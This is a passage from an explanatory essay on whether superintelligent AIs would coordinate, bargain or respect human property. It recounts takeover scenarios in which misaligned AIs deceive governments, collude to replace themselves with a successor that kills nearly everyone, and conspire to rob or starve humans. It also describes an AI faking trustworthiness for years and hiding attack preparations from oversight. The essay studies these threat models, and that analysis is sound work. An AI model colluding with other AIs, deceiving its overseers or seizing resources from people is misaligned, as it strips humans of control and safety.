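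AI 2027, a fictional forecast published in 2025, describes how two AIs might build a joint successor. An American AI and a Chinese AI, both misaligned, propose ending an arms race by designing a new AI, Consensus-1, to replace them both. The two governments believe its goal is for both countries to flourish. International monitors watch the chips being replaced, but humans cannot tell what Consensus-1's goals are. It pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone. Because the scenario is fiction, it is not evidence that AIs could do this, but it offers a plausible mechanism for the handover.

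Both sides replace their old AIs gradually and at the same pace. Suppose A starts with 60 units of computing power and B with 40. After each has replaced 30%, A's old system controls 42 units, B's controls 28 and the successor controls 30. If A breaks the agreement now, it has 42 units against 58. Once they have replaced a sixth of the total, A no longer has more computing power than B and the successor combined. Cheating becomes less attractive with every step, so neither side has to trust the other. Either side could hide a data center, but the successor would search for it, including on the cheater's own territory.

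A shared successor works only if it actually pursues both agents' goals. If A has hidden a flaw that makes it serve A alone, each step of the handover makes A stronger. Suppose B's goal gets 42 units if the successor is sound, nothing if it is flawed, and 32 if the agents fight. Since 42 × 0.76 is about 32, B should refuse the deal if it thinks the chance of such a flaw is more than about 24%.

The successor might also turn out to serve neither of its makers. A and B would have 80 units between them after a war. If the chance of failure is above 20%, the successor is worth less than that to them on average, and no division can satisfy both. If they could instead stay separate and police a treaty for 3 units, even a 4% chance of failure would make the successor a worse choice than the treaty. Ordinary law is therefore a serious alternative to merging whenever it works tolerably well.

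*AI 2027* describes building a treaty-abiding AI as impossible today but easy once somebody has solved alignment for superintelligence. An AI that cannot reliably give a successor its own goals cannot reliably give it compromise goals either. The successor will also keep learning and may redesign itself, so Dai's single inspection has to establish what its goals will be after it changes.

Inspecting the successor is harder when one party is much more capable than the other. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, while by the middle of that year its American counterpart is far beyond the best humans in every field. The weaker AI might miss a flaw that the stronger one had hidden. It could instead ask to build the successor itself and have the stronger AI, which is better at finding flaws, inspect it. But this would limit the successor to designs the weaker AI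 can produce, and the stronger AI could still claim that a sound design was faulty and offer a "correction".

A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), assumes that a deal is much harder to carry out. Three AIs agree to divide the universe and design an enforcer, which must run on most of the world's AI chips. Manufacturing chips that can run only the enforcer takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments enforce a public arms control treaty by shutting down roughly 90% of the computing power used for AI and cutting cables so that nobody can train new models. The only humans who know that the AIs have also divided the universe are at the highest levels of the US government. Even after the enforcer is in place, the AIs are "not entirely confident" that it has the goals they intended. This scenario is also fiction, but it shows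 that even superintelligences may need factories, inspectors and time to put a deal into effect.

### Firms run by copies of one AI

Later in 2019, Dai made a separate argument that requires neither merging nor an explicit utility function. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* begins with why companies stop growing. Larger companies can spread fixed costs over more products, but they also have more managers protecting their departments, more employees to monitor and more information that someone wants to hide. Dai argues that these coordination costs grow faster than the number of people, so at some size they cancel the advantages of growth.

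A merger of two monopolies shows what companies could gain by growing further. Suppose one company is the only maker of an engine, which costs 20 to make, and another is the only maker of a vehicle that uses it. The vehicle has no other costs, and customers buy 100 − *P* vehicles at a price of *P*. Because each company adds its own profit margin, the most profitable price is 60 for the engine maker and then 80 for the vehicle maker. A single owner would move engines between the two factories at cost and sell the vehicle for 60.

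| | Two companies | One company |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a vehicle | 80 | 60 |
| Vehicles sold | 20 | 40 |
| Combined profit | 1,200 | 1,600 |

The merged company earns 400 more, and customers pay less. But if office politics and extra supervision cost the larger company more than 400, its owners would do better to keep the two businesses separate. Dai argued that copies of one AI, all trying to do what the chief executive wants, would eliminate almost all of these costs. Nobody would have to monitor the copies for laziness or pay them to reveal what they know. Considering efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the entire economy.

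Copying is much closer to present practice than merging goals, since anyone who has a model's weights can already run many instances of it. The argument still depends on the copies staying loyal while they do different jobs and learn different things. *AGIs as collectives* warns that members of such a group may have conflicting goals. Training them as a team is also difficult, because a member that starts to learn a new skill may disrupt the others' work and lower the whole group's reward, which trains that member to stop.

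Hanson's point about matched values applies here too. A chief executive with a million loyal copies still has to find out which products people want, and a company with no competitors gets less information about what it is doing badly. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so an error that only one in ten competing companies would have made could affect the whole economy.

Such companies could grow far larger than any human company, even if these problems keep them well short of running everything. Dai expects that some countries may go further and put all their productive resources under one AI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader, and that they would then outcompete countries that refused. Fewer parties would have to reach agreements, but two such countries with different AIs would still need a way to make peace.

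## Obstacles that more capable agents would create for one another

AIs that stay separate have to bargain, and greater capability does not always make that easier. An AI that can bind itself by rewriting its own code can make credible promises, but also credible threats. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that very capable AIs might fight even when all of them would prefer another outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the paper, has produced much of the work on this problem.

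### Races to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. If two AIs claim the same resource, daring means insisting on it and swerving means giving way. The payoffs here come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
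| **A dares** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

Neither move is dominant. If B swerves, A should dare and get 5, but if B dares, A should swerve and get 1. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver must then either swerve and get 1 or dare and get −9.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this gives each agent a reason to bind itself as soon as possible, before it has learned much about the other. Suppose each AI thinks there is a probability *x* that the other has already bound itself to daring. An AI that binds itself gets −9 if the other has too, and 5 if it hasn't, because the other will see the commitment and swerve. It therefore gets 5 − 14*x* on average. An AI that waits gets 1 if the other has bound itself and 3 if it hasn't, assuming both then swerve, for an average of 3 − 2*x*. Binding is better whenever *x* is below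 1/6. If each AI puts *x* at 10%, each expects 3.6 from binding itself and 2.8 from waiting, so both bind themselves and get −9.

Being first depends on who knows about whose commitment when choosing, not on who commits earlier by the clock. If a superintelligence perfectly predicted that a simple, stubborn program would dare, it would swerve, and so lose because it knew more. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed that an AI protect itself by not simulating its rival until it has made its own commitment. But if both AIs do this, they may commit to incompatible demands. Within days the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

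Even AIs that only want to defend themselves can get into this trouble. Kokotajlo imagines two that bind themselves to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of computing power, of which A can use at most 50 and B can use all 100. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, since no other division has a larger product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 33.3 and B 66.7, two thirds of what each could use. If A insists on the first rule and B on the second, their demands add up to 116.7, and each considers the other a bully.

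Humans make threats too, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect worse from AIs. Few people can bind themselves to a lifelong vow at will, whereas an AI might only have to change its code, and could then prove that it had done so. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, and a bad reputation may do less to restrain them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* similarly warns that transparency might make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, though it would also help with cooperative commitments. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on them.

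Yudkowsky replies that a commitment benefits an agent only against others that give in to it. An agent following the rule described earlier rejects unfair demands just often enough that the other agent gains nothing by making them. If A considers 50 fair, it accepts a demand for 66.7 slightly less than 75% of the time, so B would get slightly less than 50 on average. If B knew this in advance, it would have no selfish reason to demand more than 50.

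However, B may have committed itself before it knew anything about A, and A's firmness deters B only if B expected it. In the game of Chicken, committing is worthwhile if B thinks that fewer than one in six rivals will hold firm, and AIs in a race have a reason to commit before they learn what their rivals will do. If B's demand is already fixed, Yudkowsky's rule also leaves a chance of conflict slightly above 25%. The rule would probably make such races rarer, since an AI that expects many rivals to follow the rule gains little by committing early, but it can't prevent them entirely.

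### Making failure less harmful

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) accept that negotiators may make incompatible demands and try to limit the damage. Their remedy is the safe Pareto improvement, mentioned earlier in connection with agents that read each other's code. It leaves no party worse off, however the negotiators would otherwise have behaved.

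In their example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want an oil-rich desert, and each has appointed a representative to decide whether to demand it. A country that demands the desert sends its army, and if both do so there is a devastating war. The two governments could instead tell their representatives to send only a political leader to make any demand, and to treat a clash between the leaders as being just as bad as a war, perhaps by tying the representatives' pay to it. The representatives then face the same choices with the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands, but a clash would now involve only the political leaders and not the armies.

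| | With armies | With leaders only |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the governments don't need to predict how often the representatives will demand it, because the change doesn't make any row of the table worse. Each government must make its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country that left its army at home while the other sent one would get −5.

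This works because the representatives can be paid to dislike a harmless clash. AIs that play for themselves would know that it was harmless. Sauerberg and Oesterheld offer a way to keep a clash just as bad for the players without destroying anything. In the game of Chicken above, both AIs write down "dare" or "swerve" and commit to actions that depend on what they wrote. If both write "dare", then instead of crashing they carry out an outcome worth 6 in total and pay 24 to an outsider. This leaves them with −9 each, as in a crash, so neither has any more reason to dare than before. They gain by selling the outsider the right to that payment in advance. If each AI dares with probability 1/6, the game's mixed equilibrium, both dare in one game out of 36 on average, and the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Selling it for that price raises the AIs' combined average from 5.33 to 6, the highest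 total the game allows. The outsider must have no influence on how the AIs play, and the AIs must not learn anything about each other from the price.

Agents may fail to adopt a change that would help all of them if each fears that agreeing to it will look weak. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, consider AIs that submit programs that can read each other. Each AI can add a renegotiation clause to its program. If the original demands clash, the programs propose replacement outcomes and carry one out if their proposals match. Otherwise the original demands stand. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that adding such a clause never lowers an AI's expected payoff, provided the AI is certain that no rival will punish it for doing so.

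The AIs still have to agree on a replacement, which brings back part of the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other's program. Under a similar assumption about punishment, each AI has reason to accept enough outcomes to guarantee each side at least the lowest payoff it would get from any efficient agreement. In Chicken, the efficient outcomes are 5 and 1, 3 and 3, and 1 and 5, so each AI is guaranteed at least 1 instead of −9.

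That guarantee is much better than a crash, but it may change what the AIs demand. If both get 1 when both dare, an AI does as well by daring as by swerving against a rival that dares, and better by daring against a rival that swerves. AIs that foresee this may both dare and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they could have had if both swerved. So an AI might reasonably accept a renegotiation clause only from a rival that would have made the same original demand without one.

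These remedies suit capable AIs better than humans because they need conditional commitments that both sides can verify, and the AIs would have an obvious reason to use them. But an AI that has already bound itself without a renegotiation clause can't add one later, and developers might rule out some versions by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change how it values any outcome. More powerful tools can also make agreement harder. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes, allowing payments between the players made safe improvements more common and more valuable but tended to make it harder to bargain over which one to choose.

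### Proving strength without exposing a weakness

Many conflicts start because one side cannot prove its strength. If AIs could prove their strength, for example by opening their data centers to inspectors, they might not need an agreement to share information. Suppose B's strength is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30 or 40, and other AIs concede B a share equal to the strength they expect it to have. If B stayed silent whatever its strength, it would get 25, so it does better by proving its strength if that is 30 or 40. The other AIs would then expect a silent B to have a strength of 10 or 20 and concede it only 15, so B would also prove a strength of 20. B would stay silent only if its strength were 10, and the other AIs could infer this from its silence.

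Economists call this unraveling. It can fail when disclosure uses up a lot of resources. If proof uses up 12, a B with a strength of 20 would be left with 8, less than the 10 it would get if everyone assumed the worst. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which studies managers deciding what to tell investors, proves that full disclosure can be an equilibrium as long as no manager is in that position. Unraveling can also fail when others don't know whether B can prove anything, since B may be silent only because it can't.

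A more serious problem is that the proof may reveal too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country that can prove its army is strong only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover its weak point. In the earlier war over a prize of 100, a strong B expects 30 from fighting, and A, which thinks there is a 30% chance that B is strong, demands everything. Suppose A would gain 5 and B would lose 20 if A made a sneak attack on B's weak point, but A would lose 8 if it attacked the wrong place. The weak point could be in either of two places, so A won't attack while it has to guess. If B admits the inspectors, A offers it 30 and then attacks, leaving B with 10. A strong B therefore refuses inspection and fights, so A can no longer infer from a refusal that B is weak.

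B would do better to disclose only if A had already committed to using the information fairly. DiGiovanni and Clifton give each party a device that reads the other's device before deciding what to reveal and how to act. For example, both devices could specify that A takes 60 from a strong B, takes everything from a weak B, and never attacks the weak point. A then averages 88 instead of 85, a strong B gets 40 instead of 30, and a weak B still gets nothing. If A's device is different, B's device reveals nothing and B fights.

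DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable set of payoffs in equilibrium, including efficient ones, as long as every party, whatever its private information, expects at least as much as it could get if the others did their best to punish it. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that traders can lie about what an object is worth to them, whereas here they can stay silent but cannot prove something false.

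Neither human institutions nor present AI systems have the transparency and the power to commit that DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices need. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. They suggest using something like Tennenholtz's shared computer to keep AIs from giving away secrets along with their code. The computer would be sealed and would delete its contents if a copy of an AI inside tried to send out more than the devices permit. AIs from companies that never coordinated might be unable to verify each other's devices. An AI can also prove that it owns a weapon much more easily than it can prove that it has no others. The AIs would still have to choose among the many agreements the theorem permits.

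### Lying and detecting lies

Where AIs can't prove what they say, they have to judge whether others are lying. More intelligence helps the listener, because it can check a claim against more evidence. It could compare a claim about an army, for example, with satellite images, electricity use and years of purchases. But more intelligence also helps the liar. Because the liar chooses what to lie about, it needs only one lie that the detector isn't ready for, and it can rehearse against copies of known detectors until it finds one.

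Greater capability may not make cheating easier to deter if deception and detection improve together. In the prisoner's dilemma with imperfect inspection, honesty is the better strategy only if inspectors detect more than half of all cheats. If they detect 40%, they might still detect 40% after inspectors and cheats both become ten times as capable, and cheating would remain the better strategy. Even a temporary lead for deception could do permanent harm if one successful betrayal destroys the victim.

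Nobody on either side of the dispute has shown that detection improves faster than deception, or the reverse. Which improves faster probably depends on what the AIs are lying about. An honest AI wants to be believed, so it can choose hardware and programs that are easy to check, which a liar then has to imitate. However intelligent the liar is, it can't produce a valid proof of a false statement about a short program, but it might well imitate the outward signs of a neural network with good intentions. More capable AIs should therefore find it easier to trust each other about deposits, computer chips and simple programs, but they have less reason to expect the same improvement for promises about what a whole mind will do.

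### Stranger minds, easier escape and bigger problems

Some critics of the idea that AIs will coordinate well point out that AIs could differ from each other far more than humans do. People predict one another partly by imagining what they would do themselves, which works because human brains are much alike. An AI with an unfamiliar design and an unfamiliar goal might be much harder to predict.

This is a disadvantage if AIs have to rely on guesswork, and it weakens the case for cooperation based only on similar reasoning. It matters less where they can inspect each other or put assets under the control of a small program, since B can then rely on the program without understanding A. AIs from different developers may also resemble each other, because developers use similar methods and train on much of the same text. Different goals can even make deals easier, since an AI that wants steel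 and one that wants computing time have more to trade than two that both want steel.

Copying would make agreements between AIs harder to enforce. A human who breaks a contract has only one body, which the authorities can usually find, but an AI could leave copies of itself in many countries, break an agreement and carry on under another name. If AIs can create new identities at will, nobody can distinguish a returning cheat from an honest newcomer, so the threat of a bad reputation no longer deters cheating.

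The usual answer is to make newcomers pay a deposit, which they lose if they cheat. The deposit has to be larger when victims are less likely to detect the cheating. Honest newcomers have to pay it too, which slows trade but doesn't stop it. Copies also need chips and electricity, which are harder to hide than a file. Others can punish an AI by taking its resources, even if they can never delete it. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, doesn't gain much from the survival of its copies if it loses its factories. Deposits work least well against an AI that would get nearly everything it wants from a single betrayal, because no deposit it could afford would be large enough to deter it.

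A final objection is that more powerful agents take on harder problems. Modern states coordinate on a scale that no band of hunter-gatherers could match, yet they still fail to agree about arms and pollution, which were much smaller problems for hunter-gatherers. Superintelligences might likewise get better at coordination while the number of things they need to coordinate grows just as fast. Twenty AIs form 190 pairs that might need an agreement, and a thousand form 499,500.

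But those thousand AIs could all sign one standard contract instead of negotiating separately. Facing harder problems also wouldn't make the old ones difficult again. States that can't agree on a climate treaty still deliver each other's mail. Superintelligences might disagree for centuries about how to divide the galaxies and still settle smaller questions in seconds, which for them could include who owns everything on Earth.

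## Property rights as protection for weaker parties

Humans own nearly everything of value on Earth today. If superintelligences could take it whenever they acted together, humans would keep their property only as long as the superintelligences had reasons to leave it alone. Defenders of the market-based view argue that those reasons might come from what AIs need from one another and what humans could still sell them.

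### Choosing a country to retire to

In 2009 Hanson asked a class of law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak, short-lived robots with a lower status than humans. At a workshop around the same time, about two dozen experts mostly agreed that it was very important to give robots the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing the importance of law.

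He asked them to imagine having to emigrate. Emigrants want good work, cheap goods and protection from theft and violence. Hardly any would look for a country whose people were short and sickly, or choose one by how its inhabitants answered surveys about their values. Hanson expected humans to be in the emigrants' position while robots were not vastly more capable than people. His comparison with retirees, which Dai later disputed, applied to the time after that, when humans would have little work to offer and would mostly need protection. In a rich enough economy, even a small share would be plenty. If output grew a thousandfold and humans received 1% of it, they would have ten times as much as the whole world produces now.

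The comparison assumes that robots would apply the same law to humans as to one another. Many countries have separate rules for foreigners, for example about who may buy land. A retiree can also find out how a country has treated earlier arrivals and leave if things get worse, whereas humans in a robot society could do neither.

Some readers objected that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can give them other good values too. But Hanson's idea could work with robots that don't value the law, as long as each one obeys because the others would punish it for stealing. Anyone defending the idea would then have to explain why the others would punish a theft from humans.

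### Admitting AIs to existing institutions

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson propose in *Gaming the Future* to bring AIs into existing human institutions instead of building a single AI with the right goals. In the chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, they describe civilization itself as a superintelligence. It combines the knowledge of many people and organizations, and mostly serves them because they deal with each other voluntarily.

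Such a system doesn't require its members to agree about what is good. The three writers compare it to the United States Constitution, which gave officials limited powers and set institutions against each other. The Constitution's main purpose was to avoid tyranny, which is easier than designing the best possible government. They think people similarly need not worry about an AI that wants ever more resources if it can get them only by trading.

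The protection property rights give weaker parties depends on how large an AI is compared with the rest of the world. A relatively small AI needs other people and AIs to work with it, so it gains from upholding those rights. If it grew until the rest of the world was not much bigger, it might do better by force, and nobody could rely on dealings staying voluntary. Attempts to build a singleton are also dangerous before they succeed, because a nuclear power that expected a rival's AI to take over the world would have a reason to strike first, even if the AI could never have done it.

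To prevent takeovers, *Welcome New Players* calls for computer security that works however intelligent the attacker is, and for watchers who also watch one another. Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, the book's next chapter, adds a system of property rights and a physical means of enforcing it. However, *Welcome New Players* also warns that AIs might cooperate better than humans by making binding commitments. Limiting each AI's power would then be a poor safeguard. If 20 AIs each hold 5% of the world's power, 11 that can bind themselves to act together hold 55%.

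### The fear of being next

Assadi offers a reason why AIs might protect even humans who were no use to them. His argument has five premises:

1. There are several powerful AIs, and none can defeat all the others.
2. AIs can own property and earn wages, so they have something to lose.
3. They cannot coordinate perfectly, so they need property rights to deal with one another.
4. If they took what humans own, each would become less confident of keeping its own property.
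5. Each would lose more in this way than it gained from its share of the loot.

Assadi illustrates the loss of confidence with Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for every other American. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He accepts that they hold back partly out of concern for Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. People would work and invest less, so even people who hadn't been robbed would find little to buy, as happened in Russia after the Bolsheviks nationalized industry.

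Alaskans don't have to be useful, popular or well armed for this to work, and by Assadi's argument humans wouldn't either. But the example can't show how strong the fear would be by itself, because Americans would also be held back by moral reasons and family ties, which AIs might not have.

Assadi rejects the idea that humans respect property because of instincts that AIs would lack. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who described hunter-gatherers forcing successful hunters to hand over their catch and occasionally murdering those who were not generous enough. Secure private property came later, as a solution to a problem that any large society has, so AIs could adopt it too. But Boehm's hunters also show that a society can keep quite different rules for a very long time.

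Conspiracies are hard to organize, which gives weaker parties some further protection. Suppose 20 equally powerful AIs uphold the law together, and one of them wants a majority to rob humans. It has to recruit ten others, and any of them could report the plot. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is only about 35%. But an AI that could read the others' code would know whom to ask, so its plot would be far less likely to be reported.

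Assadi points out that an AI that wanted paperclips could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and that it would compare this option with the likely results of a revolt. He adds that companies could recover their training costs only by training AIs that wanted to hand over their wages. This would give companies a commercial incentive to solve alignment, which Salib and Goldstein leave out of their model. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that letting AIs own their labor would cost humans little if the AIs were already aligned, because the AIs could donate their income. However, a misaligned AI might also hand over its wages for years to win people's trust, so a company could be paid in full without having aligned it.

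### Three rules that could replace property for all

Assadi recognizes that AIs could settle on a different focal point. He considers three.

The first is that a single superintelligence owns everything, with no other agents to alarm. This could happen if one AI improved itself very rapidly, which he gives a 5–10% chance. Otherwise he expects AIs to overtake humans at different tasks at different times. They would work within human property law for years, and later AIs would inherit that law.

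AIs might instead respect the property only of agents with superhuman skill at coordination. Assadi doubts that such agents could act as a unified group, and also thinks this rule would be harder to use if AIs differed widely in skill. An AI only slightly above the threshold would have good reason to fear that the others would raise it.

The last possibility is that AIs respect one another's property only because they are all AIs. Assadi answers that there are countless ways to divide the world into two groups, and most never lead to war. He finds it just as natural for humans and AIs to form mixed coalitions, or for some AIs to band together against others. He also thinks the values of most leading AI models are closer to his own than the average person's are. But he accepts that enslaving AIs could make the line between humans and AIs important, since slave revolts have often ended in massacres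 of free people. He gives this as another reason to grant AIs rights.

This last rule is the hardest to dismiss, because the line between humans and AIs is easy to see. If AIs robbed the weakest tenth of all property owners, the next weakest would worry, but if they robbed only humans, each AI could assume that no AI would ever be in that position. The precedent would be more worrying for AIs that expected to become obsolete, since newer models might treat them as they had treated humans. The line would also be less obvious in a world with many kinds of AI and many companies that included both AIs and humans.

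### Three agents dividing a fixed sum

A simple game shows how much the fear of being the next to lose property protects weaker parties. Three AIs, A, B and C, start with 30 units each, and any two can impose a new division of the 90 units on the third.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A and B rob C | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| C and B rob A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A and C rob B | 40 | 0 | 50 |

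Each time a new majority forms, both its members gain. This can go on forever, because in any division at least one AI has something that the other two can take and share. No AI is ever safe, even one that has just won. All three could therefore benefit from a rule against taking another's holdings, with any two defending the third.

To see whether they would keep such a rule, suppose the 90 units are a yearly income. If A and B rob C, each gets 45 this year. After that, nobody trusts the rule, and fighting and lower investment reduce the total to 60 a year, or an average of 20 for each AI. Let *d* be how much an AI values a unit next year compared with a unit now. Keeping the rule forever is worth 30/(1 − *d*) to A, and breaking it is worth 45 + 20*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping it is worth more if *d* is above 0.6. If *d* is 0.9, for example, keeping the rule is worth 300 and breaking it is worth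 225, so A leaves C alone. This is a simple version of Assadi's argument, and it holds whether or not C produces anything that A wants.

Now suppose A and B can bind themselves permanently, so that neither can ever join C against the other. They rob C and get 45 each every year, which is worth 450 to each if *d* is 0.9. C can't buy either of them off, and neither has to fear being robbed next. The rule that protected C is worth less to them than their pact. This would be true even if the robbery damaged the economy, as long as A and B still had more than 60 of the 90 units a year to share.

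A and B can gain by robbing C even if the pact might break down. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that it does, after which everyone is back to 20 on average. If *d* is 0.9, A and B do better by robbing C when that chance is below one in six, so the pact needs to last only about six years on average. If they are more patient and *d* is 0.99, the chance must be below about 1.5% a year, which means the pact must last about 66 years on average. Patient AIs would therefore be harder to tempt, but they might also put more effort into making a pact last.

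Binding pacts could also protect C. Before anyone has signed, none of the three knows which two will agree first. If each is equally likely to be left out, each has a two-thirds chance of joining a pact and an expected income of 30 a year, the same as under the rule, or less if robbery destroys anything. The three AIs might then prefer to bind themselves to the rule. But this reasoning holds only if each of them is unsure who will lose. If C is the only one that can't make a binding commitment, A and B already know it will be C. Humans might be in C's position among AIs that can read and rewrite their own code.

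### Repeated trade between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein's argument relies instead on trade between humans and AIs. Their model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can either attack the other or ignore it. Humans could attack by shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals, while AIs attack by permanently disempowering humans. These are their illustrative payoffs under present law, with the AIs' payoff first.

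| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. Giving them only a right not to be deleted helps in some cases. Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans go on exploiting AIs but treat them better, so that AIs get 1,500 if they obey and humans get 3,500. AIs then prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, this arrangement couldn't work, because AIs would need more than 1,000 to keep the peace, which would leave humans with less than 3,000. AIs would also doubt that humans would honor the right for long, since whatever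 it gives AIs comes from humans.

A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary deals that make both sides better off, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have got from an attack.

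| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Trading is now the best reply to a partner that trades, but attacking is still the best reply to one that attacks, so both peace and war are equilibria. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help each side expect the other to choose peace. They would grant rights early, while humans could still easily control AIs and take everything they produced, because giving up that power would show that humans were sincere.

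The figure of 1,667 deals makes peace look easier to sustain than it would be. In the model, an AI that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, whatever it has already earned. A real AI would keep its earlier earnings and compare an attack only with the deals still to come. Salib and Goldstein also ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But if an AI values each deal at *d* times the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above about 0.9994. An AI that discounts the future by 5% a year and makes one deal a day would value all its future deals at about 21,000 and keep the peace, but if it made only one deal a week, it would value them at about 3,000 and attack.

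Property rights keep the peace only if AIs expect a great deal of future trade with humans. If both sides knew when humans would run out of things to sell, AIs would plan to attack before that date, and humans who foresaw this would have a reason to attack even earlier. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace is stable only if the trading has no fixed end.

They also exclude AIs that could defeat humans while giving up and risking almost nothing. They think only an extremely powerful AI could do this. Its weapons would have to be cheap, leave the world's resources intact and work before humans could destroy those resources in retaliation. Humans could make an AI lose more by attacking, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to find a way around such measures. If he is right, this model describes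 only the years before superintelligences arrive.

Rights could make things worse if AIs used their earnings to become that powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence. Courts could punish violations by taking the AIs' property, but they would have to discover the violations in time, and AIs secretly preparing an attack would try hard to hide them.

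The model treats all AIs as one player, so peace between humans and AIs doesn't depend on AIs failing to coordinate. Salib and Goldstein warn that rights might stop keeping humans safe if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies of itself, so they oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce. Their argument could still hold if AIs coordinated perfectly, provided human labor stayed valuable enough. Assadi's argument could hold even if AIs no longer needed human labor, but it would fail if they coordinated perfectly. Neither argument would apply to superintelligences that coordinated well and had no use for human workers.

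### Comparative advantage and the price of food

Humans might have something to sell even if AIs were better at every task. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in fees. The accountant is slower at taxes but gives up less by doing them, which economists call a comparative advantage.

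An AI that wanted to discover as many prime numbers as possible might pay humans to look after its servers. Robots could do the job better, but controlling them would take computing power away from the search. Paying humans makes sense if the AI is short of chips, which humans don't need to live. But if it is short of energy, humans compete with it for that energy. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and let humans starve.

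Even when humans have a comparative advantage, it may not earn them much. Suppose a robot can do an hour of human work using 50 cents' worth of electricity and some chip time. No AI will pay a human more than the robot costs. If the chip time is worth $100, a human can earn up to $100.50 an hour. If chips become so plentiful that the same chip time is worth 10 cents, a human can earn at most 60 cents.

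In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) explains how this could happen across a whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace human workers in every task. In his model, output is *AL*<sup>*a*</sup>*K*<sup>*b*</sup>*W*<sup>*c*</sup>, where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labor, *K* is capital such as machines and factories, and *W* is land. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labor. If AIs multiply labor and capital by *k* while the amount of land stays fixed, wages are multiplied by *k*<sup>−*c*</sup>. For example, if *c* is 0.1 and labor and capital both grow a thousandfold, wages fall by half unless technology improves enough to make up for it.

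Technology might well keep wages up for many years, because AIs would also speed up research. But Barnett argues that it can't improve forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AIs will push wages down. In the past, wages could not stay below the cost of enough food to live on, because workers would starve and the survivors could then ask for more. If AIs needed less energy than a human, wages could stay below that level. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

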